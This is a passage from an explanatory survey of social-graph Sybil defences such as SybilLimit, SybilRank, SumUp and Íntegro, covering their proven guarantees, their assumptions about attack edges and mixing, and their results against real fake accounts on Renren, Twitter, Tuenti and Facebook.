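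If there are a million honest accounts and the designer sets both error rates at 5%, at least 950,000 of those accounts each have at least a 95% chance that the guarantee will hold. When it holds, an account acting as verifier wrongly refuses at most 50,000 honest accounts. The remaining accounts, at most 50,000 and usually near attack edges, get some protection but no proven limit.

The 95% probability applies to each verifier separately, not to all of them at once. Different verifiers may also refuse different people. An organiser who ran the check from one trusted account would face up to a 5% chance of failure, plus the risk that the guarantee did not cover that account at all.

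The proof uses Markov's inequality to bound the number of Sybils that match the verifier's honest routes, so making the permitted chance of failure ten times smaller makes the cap ten times larger. "Order log n" also leaves out a constant factor, so the theorem alone does not give the figure of 10 Sybils per attack edge, which comes from the simulations.

Yu argues that many systems can tolerate these errors. A backup service that wrongly distrusts 20% of honest computers loses 20% of its storage, and a recommendation system can still use the votes of the other 80%. The argument is weaker for a public consultation, because the people it refuses may hold different opinions from those it accepts. Before testing on real networks, Yu and colleagues also removed accounts with fewer than five links and did not count them as refusals.

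No method based on mixing time alone can do much better than SybilLimit. Yu and colleagues proved this by attaching a small, fixed number of Sybils to the honest region through each attack edge. With only three Sybils behind each edge, for example, the graph still mixes about as fast as an ordinary social network, and the Sybils look like real people with few friends. Any such method must therefore accept at least a constant number of Sybils per attack edge. SybilLimit's cap is higher than this minimum by a factor of order log n.

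### SybilRank

SybilGuard and SybilLimit were designed for networks in which each member knows only its own links. A company that runs a social network can see the whole graph, and Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for that case. SybilRank ranks accounts by how likely they are to be Sybils so staff know which to inspect first.

SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds. At each step, every account passes all its trust to its neighbours in equal parts, so the trust on account v after step i is

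T_i(v) = sum of T_(i−1)(u) / deg(u), over every neighbour u of v

where deg(u) is the number of links that u has. This is the same calculation as the chance that a random walk from the seeds is at v after i steps. SybilRank stops after order log n steps, before trust has had time to spread evenly through the Sybil region, and divides each account's trust by its number of links.

In the nine-account example with A and D as seeds, honest accounts have between 4.6% and 7.4% of the trust per link after four steps. The Sybils have between 0.8% and 2.8%, so every honest account ranks above every Sybil. If trust kept spreading, all nine accounts would end up with 4.2% per link and the ranking would be useless. Dividing by the number of links prevents a Sybil from ranking above an honest person with few links just because it has many fake friends.

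SybilRank guarantees that the total number of Sybils ranked above honest accounts is of order g·log n, as with SybilLimit. This assumes a fast-mixing honest region and attack edges that fall at random among honest accounts. An attacker who befriends people close to the seeds can get more Sybils ranked above honest accounts. The theorem holds for any number of seeds, but it does not limit how many honest accounts may end up near the bottom of the list. SybilRank therefore sets no cut-off. Staff inspect samples from different parts of the ranking and decide where to look more closely.

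The ranking also worsens gradually as attack edges accumulate. Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 Sybils to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, a random honest account outranked a random Sybil about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Using many seeds helps when honest people form separate communities, because trust can start in each one. Alvisi and colleagues found this promising in practice but doubted it gives a strong guarantee in the worst case. A seed next to an attack edge could send much of its trust to a small group of Sybils and lift them to the top of the list. Cao and colleagues' proof largely avoids this problem by assuming that attack edges are random.

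### SumUp limits votes, not accounts

In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues classify SybilGuard and SybilLimit as Sybil detection because they label each account as trustworthy or not, even though they let some Sybils through. Any application can then use the same labels. Sybil tolerance instead limits the effect accounts can have without labelling them, so an account's vote may count on one question and not on another.

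*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system that applies Sybil tolerance to votes. SumUp is the closest fit to preference data because it limits fake votes directly and lets the organiser either count or average the votes it collects.

SumUp connects each voter to a trusted account, the vote collector, through a path of links. Each link can carry only a limited number of votes. If every link could carry one, an attacker with g attack edges could deliver at most g votes on a question, even with a million Sybils. But a collector with two links could then receive only two votes, because honest votes would have to pass through those links too.

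To avoid this, SumUp gives the links near the collector more capacity. Suppose the collector has two links and wants to receive up to six votes. It issues six tickets and sends three along each link. Each neighbour keeps one ticket and passes one to each of two accounts further out. The collector's links can then carry three votes each, the next four links two each, and all other links one. The six accounts that kept a ticket form an "envelope" around the collector, and votes from the rest of the network can enter through them.

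SumUp starts with 100 tickets and keeps doubling that number while the votes it collects exceed half of the tickets, so the envelope grows with turnout. If the envelope stays small relative to the network, most attack edges will lie outside it and carry at most one vote each.

Tran and colleagues proved that, when attack edges are random and the network is well connected, the expected number of fake votes per attack edge is

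1 + order (C/n)·log C

where C is the number of tickets and n is the number of accounts in the network. The chance that any attack edge falls inside the envelope is less than gC/n. With a million accounts, 1,000 tickets and 100 attack edges, that is less than 10%, so there is at least a 90% chance that each edge yields no more than one vote.

These systems differ greatly when turnout is low. Suppose 1,000 honest people vote and an attacker wants a tenth of all votes, which takes about 111 fake ones. In a network of a million accounts, at the simulated rates, the attacker would need about 111 attack edges against SumUp, about 11 against SybilLimit, and one against SybilGuard.

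SumUp loses some of this advantage when most of the network votes. The envelope then covers much of the graph, and the proven cap rises to order log n votes per attack edge. This would happen in a consultation that built a trust graph only among its own participants, because almost everyone in the graph would be voting. In simulations of full turnout on the YouTube network, SumUp admitted more than one fake vote per attack edge, but still far fewer than SybilLimit.

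SumUp also discards some honest votes. In a network where every account has d links, the proof guarantees that it will collect, on average, at least a fraction

((d − λ) / d) × (1 − C/n)

of the votes when C honest people vote. Here λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, and it is smaller when the network is better connected. In a large network with 10 links per account, λ cannot be much below 6, so the theorem guarantees only about 40% of honest votes. Simulations on the YouTube, Flickr and artificial networks gave much better results. SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes when under 1% of honest users voted, and more than 80% when a tenth did.

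An organiser risks a much worse result than the average if the collector happens to be linked directly to the attacker. Tran and colleagues tested a case in which one of the collector's four links was an attack edge. With 400 honest people voting, the attacker could deliver 800 fake votes.

When the collector marks a vote as fake, SumUp penalises every link on the vote's path, gives those links fewer tickets in future, and eventually removes the worst. In the test, the attacker's capacity fell from 800 votes to 97 after one round of feedback, and SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges after 12 rounds.

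This works when the collector can check the facts, for instance by finding that a highly rated file contains a virus. On questions of preference, penalising voters for unpopular answers would remove honest minorities along with the Sybils.

The cap also applies to each question separately, so an attacker with 100 attack edges can cast up to about 100 votes on every question in a consultation. Limiting votes per prompt would not help in a ratings dataset where only one person judges each prompt.

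### A whitelist for one community

SybilLimit's guarantee depends on the honest region being well connected as a whole. If the region consists of several close-knit communities with few links between them, a verifier in one may be unable to tell another honest community from a group of Sybils. Alvisi and colleagues therefore proposed the more modest goal of giving each honest account a list of trustworthy accounts within its own community.

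Their method uses personalised PageRank. A random walk starts at the seed. At each step, it returns to the seed with probability α and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. It returns after 1/α steps on average, so it spends most of its time near the seed. The method divides the share of time the walk spends at each account by the account's number of links, and ranks accounts by the result.

The guarantee applies to a community S of honest accounts with mixing time τ only if the number of links between S and all other accounts, honest or not, is well below |S|/τ, where |S| is the number of accounts in S. For example, a community of 5,000 accounts with a mixing time of 10 steps must have well below 500 such links. The proof also assumes that the honest network has a few very popular accounts and many with few links, and it sets α to 1/(10τ).

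Under these conditions, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the members of the community S can serve as seeds, where ε is any chosen constant up to one half. From any of these seeds, almost all of the first |S| places in the ranking go to members of S, and the share that goes to outsiders shrinks towards zero as the community grows. Since there is one place per member, the number of members wrongly left out equals the number of outsiders let in. A seed picked at random from the community has a chance of up to ε of lacking this guarantee.

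Researchers disagree about whether a walk should return to its seed. Cao and colleagues avoided returns in SybilRank because they give high trust to any Sybils close to a seed. Alvisi and colleagues replied that walks of varying length can find narrower bottlenecks than SybilRank's fixed-length walks. They tested their method on a Facebook network of 63,392 accounts with a fake copy of the same size attached. With attack edges equal to 5% of honest links, the whitelist separated honest accounts from Sybils about as well as SybilLimit did at 1%. They did not run SybilRank in this comparison, and the theorem does not cover the fast approximation of personalised PageRank that they used.

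The whitelist may leave out every honest person outside the seed's community. An organiser who wanted to hear from a whole country would have to combine lists from many communities, and Alvisi and colleagues left open the problem of protecting everyone in a network made up of many communities.

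## What do the guarantees assume about attack edges and honest users?

The guarantees of SybilLimit and SybilRank hold only if attack edges are few, honest accounts are well connected to one another, and the trust seed is honest. SybilRank's proof also assumes that attack edges fall at random among honest accounts, as does SumUp's limit on fake votes. Mohaisen and Kim (2013) explain in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* that good connections among honest accounts ensure that a defence accepts them, while having few attack edges limits how many Sybils it accepts.

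### If attack edges are not scarce

SybilLimit's proof relies twice on attack edges being scarce. One part of the guarantee weakens gradually as attack edges increase, because each edge gives the attacker a limited number of places to register Sybils in the honest region. Doubling the attack edges roughly doubles the Sybils that get in.

The other part, the ceiling on how many newcomers each of the verifier's routes may admit, can fail completely. In the simulations by Yu and colleagues, once the average number admitted per route was high enough, the ceiling was four times that average. Suppose a fraction f of the verifier's routes cross an attack edge, and the attacker adds x Sybils to each of them. The average rises by fx and the ceiling by 4fx, so the attacker can add another 4fx to each route, and so on. The total added to each route is

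x + 4fx + (4f)²x + … = x / (1 − 4f)

This total is finite only if f is below a quarter, because at a quarter or more, each round of Sybils makes room for another at least as large. In a consultation with 1,000 honest participants who each have ten honest links, about 290 randomly placed attack edges would raise f to a quarter if routes are ten steps long.

How many attack edges an attacker can create depends on what a link means in the network. *SybilFrame* (2015) points out that many Twitter users follow back anyone who follows them, some to gain followers and others out of courtesy. Attack edges are plentiful in such a network, and honest accounts may be hard to separate from Sybils.

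### How many attack edges hide the Sybils?

A group's conductance is low when only a small share of its members' links lead outside it. In the nine-account graph from the earlier random-walk example, the four Sybils' link counts add up to 11 and one link leads to an honest account, so their conductance is 1/11, or about 0.09. The conductance of a whole graph is that of its narrowest bottleneck. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues note in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* that a family of networks is fast mixing exactly when its conductance does not shrink towards zero as the networks grow.

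Alvisi and colleagues proved that an attacker with enough attack edges can leave conductance almost unchanged. If the honest network has m links and conductance φ, the number needed is of order

φ × m × log(1/φ)

With that many attack edges, the combined graph's conductance will very probably stay within a constant factor of φ. In that case, a defence that looks for an unusually narrow bottleneck will not find one. The theorem assumes the Sybils are at least as well connected among themselves as honest people are, which the attacker can easily arrange.

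They tested this on the Facebook network from their whitelist experiment, which has 63,392 accounts, 816,886 links and an estimated conductance of 0.020. The formula gives about 64,000 attack edges, equal to 8% of the number of honest links. They attached a fake copy of the network using attack edges equal to about 1% of the honest links, then about 10%.

| Attack edges | Conductance of the whole graph | Conductance of the Sybil region |
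|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | – |
| 8,119 (1%) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 81,434 (10%) | 0.020 | 0.047 |

The last column follows from the numbers of links. At 1%, the boundary between honest accounts and Sybils is the narrowest bottleneck in the graph. At 10%, that boundary is more than twice as wide as the narrowest bottleneck, which is somewhere else, such as between two honest communities. A defence that split the graph at its narrowest point would then separate honest people from one another.

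An attacker needs about 1.3 attack edges per honest account to reach 10%, which is realistic only where links are easy to make.

Alvisi and colleagues also ranked the accounts in this network with SybilLimit and with their own whitelist method, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. SybilLimit worked very well with attack edges at 1% of honest links, but got worse quickly as the share rose towards 10%. The whitelist method got worse slowly and still did fairly well at 10%. It also had the harder task, because it ranked all 63,392 accounts, while SybilLimit ranked only the 40,757 left after poorly connected ones were removed.

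### If honest accounts are not well connected

SybilLimit's proof assumes that the last link of a short route is a random choice from all links in the honest region. If a community has few links to the outside, most routes that start there also end there. These routes seldom end on the same link as the routes of a verifier in another community, so the verifier rejects honest users.

Longer routes would reach these communities but also more Sybils. Yu notes that SybilLimit can work on a network that mixes more slowly, but the number of Sybils accepted per attack edge rises in proportion to the mixing time. Routes of 1,500 steps could let in about 150 times as many Sybils per attack edge as routes of ten steps, and in a network of a million honest accounts, the guarantee would also require well under 667 attack edges.

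Researchers disagree about how fast real social networks mix. In 2008, Yu and colleagues presented what they called the first evidence of fast mixing, using data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers in which they linked co-authors. SybilLimit worked well with routes of 10 steps on Friendster and LiveJournal and 15 on DBLP. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that these networks contain many close-knit groups, but concluded that the sparse links between groups were enough for fast mixing.

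That was indirect evidence, because it showed that SybilLimit accepted few Sybils on these networks without measuring how fast they mixed. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), measured mixing directly on 15 datasets with between about 4,000 and 1.1 million accounts. They asked how many steps a walk needs, from the worst starting account, to get within a distance ε of its long-run chances. A distance of 0.1 means that, for any set of accounts, the chance of the walk being in that set is within ten percentage points of its long-run value. One of their methods uses a lower bound,

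mixing time ≥ μ / (2(1 − μ)) × ln(1/(2ε))

where μ is a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the chances of stepping from each account to each other account. It is close to 1 when the graph has a narrow bottleneck. For YouTube, μ was about 0.998, so a walk needs at least 396 steps to get within 0.1.

LiveJournal needed about 1,500 to 2,500 steps by this measure, compared with the 10 that Yu and colleagues had used. DBLP, YouTube and two large Facebook samples needed between 100 and about 400. SybilLimit's proof defines fast mixing even more strictly, requiring a distance of about one divided by the number of accounts.

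Part of the disagreement arises because mixing time is defined by the worst starting account, and most accounts do better. In one Facebook sample of a million accounts, 100-step walks from the best-placed tenth of starting accounts came within 0.00001 of their long-run probabilities, while the worst-case calculation gave only 0.01. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) cites later experimental evidence that networks like DBLP mix slowly in the worst case but fast on average. SybilLimit may also work with looser mixing than its proof requires. Even so, Mohaisen and colleagues found that in most of their networks, most accounts needed walks longer than 10 or 15 steps.

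On a network that mixes fast on average, SybilLimit may accept most honest accounts but still refuse nearly everyone in a few isolated groups, and a consultation should worry about losing those people. Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on real networks and counted the Sybils it accepted, but Mohaisen and colleagues object that Yu's team did not report how many honest accounts it refused.

### When the honest region is several communities

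In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) ran SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a related method, SybilInfer, on an artificial network of two honest communities with 256 accounts each. All four methods ranked the trusted account's own community first. Their rankings otherwise had little in common, which suggests that each method mainly finds the community around the trusted account.

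They then made a series of networks with fewer and fewer links between the two honest communities, without changing how many links each account had. They attached 256 Sybils to each network with 40 attack edges. As the communities separated, all the defences got worse, until they did little better than guessing. By then only five links joined the two honest communities, while 40 joined the Sybils to honest accounts.

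The same pattern appeared in eight real networks, including email, Facebook and co-authorship networks. Viswanath and colleagues attached Sybils to each, with attack edges equal to 5% of the honest links. The defences tended to be less accurate in networks that divided more strongly into communities, with a correlation of −0.81. Eight networks are a small sample, but the same effect appeared in the artificial networks, where only community structure varied.

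The first two assumptions also tend to conflict. Attack edges are scarcest in networks whose links represent real acquaintance, and Mohaisen and colleagues found that these networks tend to mix slowly. Networks with looser links, such as Facebook, tended to mix faster but are easier for Sybils to join. LiveJournal is an exception because it mixed slowest of all, even though people can link there without having met.

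### Removing poorly connected accounts

Before their tests, Yu and colleagues removed accounts with fewer than five links, which makes a network mix faster. The removal has to be repeated because each removed account leaves its neighbours with one fewer link. Alvisi and colleagues did the same to four networks that they assumed contained only honest accounts.

| Network | Accounts before | Accounts after | Share removed | Conductance before and after |
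|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 63,392 | 40,757 | 36% | 0.020 → 0.023 |
| DBLP | 718,115 | 191,172 | 73% | 0.016 → 0.020 |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 26,588 | 5,624 | 79% | 0.020 → 0.040 |
| Wiki-Talk (Wikipedia editors) | 92,117 | 13,069 | 86% | 0.047 → 0.333 |

Pruning made Wiki-Talk much better connected but removed more than 85% of its accounts. SybilLimit in effect treats every removed account as a Sybil. On DBLP, pruning removed almost three quarters of the accounts but increased conductance only slightly, and SybilLimit still performed poorly.

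Pruning is not always necessary. With attack edges at 1% of honest links, SybilLimit did almost as well on the full Facebook network as on the pruned one, and only slightly worse on the full Epinions network. An organiser could compare results on the full and pruned networks before excluding anyone.

Mohaisen and Hollenbeck, in *Improving Social Network-based Sybil Defenses by Rewiring and Augmenting Social Graphs*, propose changing or adding links instead of removing people. They found that fast-mixing networks tend to have one large core. Extra links could help isolated honest people, but an added link is not evidence that two people trust each other. An organiser who does not know which accounts are fake could also link Sybils to the honest region.

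### If the seed is dishonest or easy to reach

If the only seed were a Sybil, the same calculation would favour the Sybil region. If SybilRank used ten seeds and one were dishonest, that seed would start with a tenth of all the trust and could pass most of it to a small group of Sybils.

An honest seed can also be badly placed, because a walk that starts next to an attack edge is much more likely than average to cross it. In the nine-account graph, a four-step walk ends on a Sybil 15% of the time if it starts at A or D, and 28% of the time if it starts at E, the honest account with the attack edge. With E as the only seed, SybilRank's calculation ranks two of the Sybils, X and Y, above two of the honest accounts, B and D, even though B and D are linked directly to E.

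Some of the proofs assume that attack edges fall at random, because a given seed is then unlikely to be close to one if there are few of them. SybilLimit's theorem does not need this assumption, because it leaves out a small fraction of honest verifiers, usually those near attack edges. Yu and colleagues also tested clustered attack edges and got similar results. In a network where every member runs the check, a badly placed attack edge harms only a few members. But if an organiser relies on one seed, an attacker who befriends people close to it could compromise the whole consultation.

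Viswanath and colleagues tested this kind of targeting on a Facebook network of 514 graduate students. They kept the number of attack edges the same but placed them among accounts closer and closer to the trusted one. The defences' accuracy fell to the level of guessing and then well below it, because the Sybils had become part of the trusted account's own community. The defences then usually ranked Sybils above honest students.

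A good result against random attack edges can therefore be misleading. Alan Mislove's community-finding algorithm did as well as purpose-built defences when attack edges were random. Alvisi and colleagues then designed an attack that needs only two attack edges to make the algorithm admit every Sybil.

When Viswanath and colleagues gave attackers 100 randomly placed attack edges, SumUp's accuracy varied widely across three networks. In some networks, even random placement put a Sybil inside the envelope of accounts around the vote collector, where it could deliver a large number of fake votes.

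An organiser can make targeting harder by choosing seeds at random and keeping them secret. But if the seeds are well-known community leaders, chosen because the organiser can verify them, an attacker may be able to guess who they are.

### Whose opinions would the defence exclude?

Newcomers have few links because they have just joined. Members of a small language group or a close religious community may have many links to one another and few to anyone else. A defence that uses only the graph can mistake a newcomer for a Sybil with one attack edge, and such a community for a Sybil region.

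Refusing honest people distorts a survey when the refusals are related to their opinions. Suppose 1,000 honest people and no Sybils vote on a proposed rule for a model. A well-connected majority of 800 people gives the rule 45% support, and a separate community of 200 gives it 90%, so overall support is 54%. If the defence refuses 5% of the majority and 60% of the smaller community, it refuses only 16% of the participants, but support among the rest falls to 49%.

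The refusal rates in this example are invented. The experiments above used networks with no record of people's opinions, so they cannot show how large the bias would be in a real consultation. An organiser could estimate the bias by comparing the opinions of accepted and refused participants, but a difference would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the defence had refused an honest minority or caught an attacker pushing one side.

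### Can organisers avoid these problems?

Viswanath and colleagues suggest giving a defence at least one seed in every community, meaning an account the organiser already knows to be honest or fake, to help it tell isolated honest groups from Sybils. The organiser must first know what the communities are, and people in any community without a seed remain at a disadvantage. A network's structure does not reveal whether an unfamiliar community is real, so someone has to check, and an attacker could offer a fake persona as the representative of an invented group. More seeds also make it more likely that one is next to an attack edge and lifts a group of Sybils up the ranking.

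An organiser could make attack edges scarcer by ignoring weak ties, meaning links between people who never interact. Viswanath and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted friend requests from almost anyone but exchanged messages with only some of their friends. But Zhong and Sastry (2017), in *Systems Applications of Social Networks*, cite two studies in which the network of people who interacted was much sparser than that of declared friends. Removing weak ties would leave newcomers with even fewer links and could cut the few that connect one community to another. The organiser would also need records of who talks to whom, which participants may reasonably refuse to provide.

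Local whitelists don't require the whole honest region to be well connected. In tests on all four networks in the table above, with 1% as many attack edges as honest links, the method ranked accounts well without removing anyone.

However, the whitelist's guarantee covers only communities with few links to outsiders, honest or not. With a mixing time of ten steps, the limit is well under one link for every ten members. Many real communities would exceed it because their members have friends elsewhere. The method might still work for them, but the theorem would not guarantee it. Isolated communities meet the condition most easily, but a single seed elsewhere in the network is also most likely to miss them.

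## How have social-graph defences done against real fake accounts?

Social-graph defences have a mixed record against real fake accounts. On the Spanish network Tuenti, SybilRank helped staff find about 180,000 fakes. On China's Renren and on Twitter, fakes had befriended so many real people that there was no bottleneck between fake and real accounts for these defences to detect. These cases are better evidence than most earlier tests, in which researchers attached artificial Sybils to a real network and chose the number of attack edges.

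### Renren: fakes that befriended real people

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examines 667,723 fake accounts banned by Renren, a social network similar to Facebook with 120 million users. Renren had found about 560,000 of them with its own methods since 2008, and the researchers' detector found the other 100,000 or so between August 2010 and February 2011. The fakes typically spread advertising and had complete, realistic profiles with attractive photographs.

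Social-graph defences expect fake accounts to cluster together, with few links to real users (attack edges), but most of Renren's fakes had no link to another fake. The paper's introduction puts this share at more than 70%, while its analysis of the links gives 80%. The higher figure fits the other data better, because the largest cluster had 63,541 members, about 69% of the linked fakes, which suggests that only about 14% of all fakes were linked to another.

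Even that largest cluster was hardly a cluster. Its members had 134,941 links to one another and 9,848,881 attack edges, or about 155 each. Its conductance was therefore

9,848,881 / (9,848,881 + 2 × 134,941) ≈ 0.97

The narrowest bottleneck in the Facebook network that Alvisi and colleagues used had a conductance of about 0.02. All 7,094 clusters on Renren had more attack edges than internal links.

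Most links between fakes seem to have been accidental. Yang and colleagues looked at 1,000 fakes from the largest cluster and found that links to other fakes appeared at random points in an account's life. An attacker who wanted the fakes to vouch for one another would have linked them at the start, and only a handful of accounts showed that pattern. The links probably arose because attackers ran their accounts with software that searched for popular users to befriend. Successful fakes were popular too, so the software sent them requests, and fakes accepted nearly every request they received.

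Real people were fairly good at spotting fakes. In a sample of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 ordinary users, recipients accepted 26% of the fakes' friend requests on average, compared with 79% of the ordinary users'. But refusals do little to hinder an attacker. At a 26% acceptance rate, gaining 155 friends takes about 600 requests, which a program could send in 30 hours at 20 an hour. The fakes also improved their chances by approaching popular users and by posing as women. Female profiles made up 77.3% of the sampled fakes, compared with 46.5% of Renren's users.

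These figures describe only the fakes that Renren caught. The researchers' detector looked partly for accounts whose friends did not know one another, so it would tend to miss a tight group of fakes. It found only about 15% of the caught fakes, so this bias cannot explain the whole pattern, but Renren's older methods may also have been biased.

Alvisi and colleagues simulated Renren's pattern on their Facebook network by giving each isolated Sybil many links to honest accounts. They measured how often five defences ranked a random honest account above a random Sybil, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

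| Defence | Honest account ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, a successor to SumUp | 49% |
| SybilLimit | 45% |
| SybilGuard | 44% |
| Whitelist based on personalised PageRank | 37% |
| Mislove's community-finding algorithm | 34% |

None of the five defences beat guessing, and the last two were clearly worse. A fake account with many friends across the network can look better connected than an honest person with only a few.

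This does not contradict the theorems, which only limit how many fakes get in per attack edge. At SybilLimit's simulated rate of about ten fakes per attack edge, the 155 attack edges of one typical fake in Renren's largest cluster would be enough to admit about 1,550 fakes, so the limit is far too high to keep fakes out.

Simple checks on behaviour did much better. Yang and colleagues' rule used the number of friend requests an account sent, the share that recipients accepted, and whether the account's friends knew one another. It caught 98.7% of the fakes in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. The test was somewhat easy, because Renren's existing methods had already caught those fakes.

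Alvisi and colleagues suggest using checks on friend-request acceptance rates to push attackers back into the pattern that graph defences can detect, in which fakes link mostly to one another. Suppose a network flags anyone whose acceptance rate is below 50%, and real people accept one in ten requests from fakes. A fake that sends ten requests to real people gets one friend and nine refusals, so it needs other fakes to accept eight more requests to reach 50%. (Alvisi and colleagues' own bound gives seven.) At Renren's 26% acceptance rate, however, a fake would need fewer than two links to other fakes for each link to a real person, so the bottleneck between fakes and real people would be much wider.

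### Twitter: a few users accepted most of the fakes

The Twitter data in *SybilFrame* show a similar pattern. The researchers kept only the links between accounts that followed each other, leaving a network of 21.3 million accounts. They treated the 145,156 accounts that Twitter had suspended as fakes. These had 18,414,469 attack edges (links to real accounts), or about 127 each, and around half of the fakes had no link to another fake.

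The attack edges were spread very unevenly. Just 16% of the fakes had 90% of the attack edges, and 90% of the attack edges led to only 3% of the real accounts. About nine in ten real users had no link to any fake. The proofs for SybilRank and SumUp assume that attack edges are random, but on Twitter they were far from random. A defence might exploit this by identifying the few people who connect with almost anyone and giving their links less weight.

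Methods that used only the graph failed on this network. SybilBelief, which repeatedly updates each account's estimated chance of being fake using its neighbours' estimates, labelled every account a fake. The 1,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious included about 16 fakes, compared with the seven or eight that would be expected in a random 1,000.

SybilFrame's own method adds classifiers trained on known fakes, and its 1,000 most suspicious accounts included 552 fakes. In its stricter setting, it caught 51% of all the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the real accounts. Across the 19.2 million active accounts, those rates mean flagging about 800,000 real accounts along with 74,000 fakes. The method's overall accuracy was 95.4%, but so few accounts were fake that labelling every account real would have been more than 99% accurate.

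Some of those 800,000 were probably fakes that Twitter had missed. Among the 100 accounts that SybilFrame ranked as most suspicious, 29 were still active, and the researchers judged 24 of these very likely to be fake. Some accounts labelled as fake may also have been real, since Twitter can suspend a real person with one account for breaking its rules.

### Tuenti: a useful list for human inspectors

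SybilRank's best result comes from Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Cao and colleagues ran it on Tuenti's August 2011 friendship network, which had about 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion links. They used an algorithm to find the network's communities, checked candidate seeds by hand, and placed trust seeds in each large community.

Inspectors then worked up from the bottom of the ranking. All of the lowest 2,000 accounts were fake. Above these, inspectors checked a random 100 accounts in each group of 50,000. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake. Higher in the ranking, the share fell to about half and then to about a tenth.

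Tuenti had relied on users to report suspicious accounts, and only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with SybilRank's list, compared with 10,300 hours with user reports.

The 90% figure is SybilRank's precision, the share of flagged accounts that were fake. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all fakes that SybilRank flagged. The 180,000 fakes it found would be 90% of the total if Tuenti had 200,000 fakes, but only 18% if it had a million.

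Cao and colleagues estimated the total number of fake accounts by sampling the whole network, but a confidentiality agreement prevented them from publishing it. The missed fakes could easily outnumber the ones found. If just 2% of the 11 million accounts ranked above the bottom 200,000 were fake, SybilRank missed about 220,000. A company that wants to save its inspectors' time can accept that, but anyone counting votes needs to know how many fakes remain.

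The researchers also set aside some of the hardest cases before they started. Some carefully maintained fakes had extremely large numbers of friends, so the team removed links from accounts with very many friends. They put off judging new accounts.

### Socialbots and Íntegro

Fake accounts can gain friends without much skill. In early 2011, Boshmaf helped run an experiment on Facebook in which automated accounts called socialbots sent friend requests to strangers. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues later used data from the experiment in *Íntegro*. Of the 8,888 recipients whose accounts were still active in 2013, 32.4% had accepted a request. According to Cao and colleagues, Facebook's automated defences detected only 20% of the socialbots, and nearly all of those after users had flagged them.

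Unlike most of Renren's fakes, the socialbots were also friends with one another. One sample of the network included 748 attack edges and 65 socialbots, with all 2,080 possible links between them. When Boshmaf and colleagues added the attack edges in the order the socialbots had made them, SybilRank's ranking got steadily worse. By the end, it placed a random real account above a random socialbot only about 70% of the time.

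Íntegro, the defence that Boshmaf and colleagues designed in response, uses ordinary account information, such as number of friends and account age, to predict which real people are likely to befriend a fake. It then gives less weight to all of those people's links and spreads trust from the seeds much as SybilRank does. Suppose a walk reaches an account with ten links, one of which leads to a likely victim. With equal weights, the walk takes that link 10% of the time. If the link's weight is cut to a tenth of the others', this drops to 0.1/9.1, or about 1%.

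Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, because an attacker can disguise a fake's profile but cannot control the profiles and habits of these victims. The predictions do not have to be very good. The classifier scored a random victim above a random non-victim 76% of the time at Tuenti and 70% of the time on the Facebook data. Even so, Íntegro ranked real accounts above socialbots more than 92% of the time in the test where SybilRank fell to about 70%.

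In February 2014, Boshmaf and colleagues ran Íntegro and SybilRank on Tuenti's daily active users. Staff again inspected random samples of 100 accounts. About 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43% of SybilRank's lowest 20,000.

SybilRank had done much better on the same network in 2011. Boshmaf and colleagues give two reasons:

- In 2011, the researchers removed links from accounts with more than 800 friends, which included an undisclosed number of fakes that had befriended many real people.
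- The 2011 test covered the whole network, including many dormant accounts, while the 2014 test covered only active users.

The fakes that SybilRank ranked too highly in 2014 had many friends. Some had more than 300, and one had 539, while the average on Tuenti was 254. Boshmaf and colleagues were testing their own system against a rival under conditions they chose, so the 43% is best read as SybilRank's result against active, well-connected fakes. Like the 2011 figure, Íntegro's 95% is limited because it measures only precision.

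Íntegro is still vulnerable to attackers who get close to the seeds. In simulations, both Íntegro and SybilRank ranked accounts poorly when the fakes were within a few links of a seed, and SybilRank did slightly better at the shortest distances.

### Facebook: using friend requests to catch new fakes

By 2019, Facebook was disabling most fake accounts during registration or within minutes afterwards. It disabled more than 2.2 billion in the first three months of that year, yet fakes still made up roughly 5% of its monthly active users. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) introduced SybilEdge, a method for detecting fake accounts that get past these early checks. It aims to catch them in their first week, before they have enough friends to do much harm.

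SybilEdge ignores the overall shape of the graph and learns from each friend request. Some people receive an unusual share of their requests from fakes, and some are much more likely to accept a real user than a fake. SybilEdge therefore updates the odds that a new account is fake by multiplying them, for each request, by

(r_fake / r_real) × (q_fake / q_real)

Here r is the chance that a fake or real user would choose that recipient, and q is the chance that the recipient would respond to such a sender as they did.

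Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a newcomer sends a request to someone who accepts 80% of real users but only 10% of fakes. If fakes and real users are equally likely to choose this person, only the response helps tell them apart. A refusal multiplies the odds that the newcomer is fake by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability from 5% to 19%. Another refusal from a similar person raises it to 52%. A refusal from someone who accepts fakes and real users at the same rate would not change the probability.

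Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of Facebook data and tested it on people who joined in the following week. Among those who had sent more than 15 friend requests, it gave a random fake a higher score than a random real user 91% of the time. This fell to 80% without information about whom newcomers chose to approach. The share of requests that recipients refused had distinguished fakes well on Renren, but on Facebook it generally achieved less than 70% by itself, because many of the new fakes were rarely or never refused.

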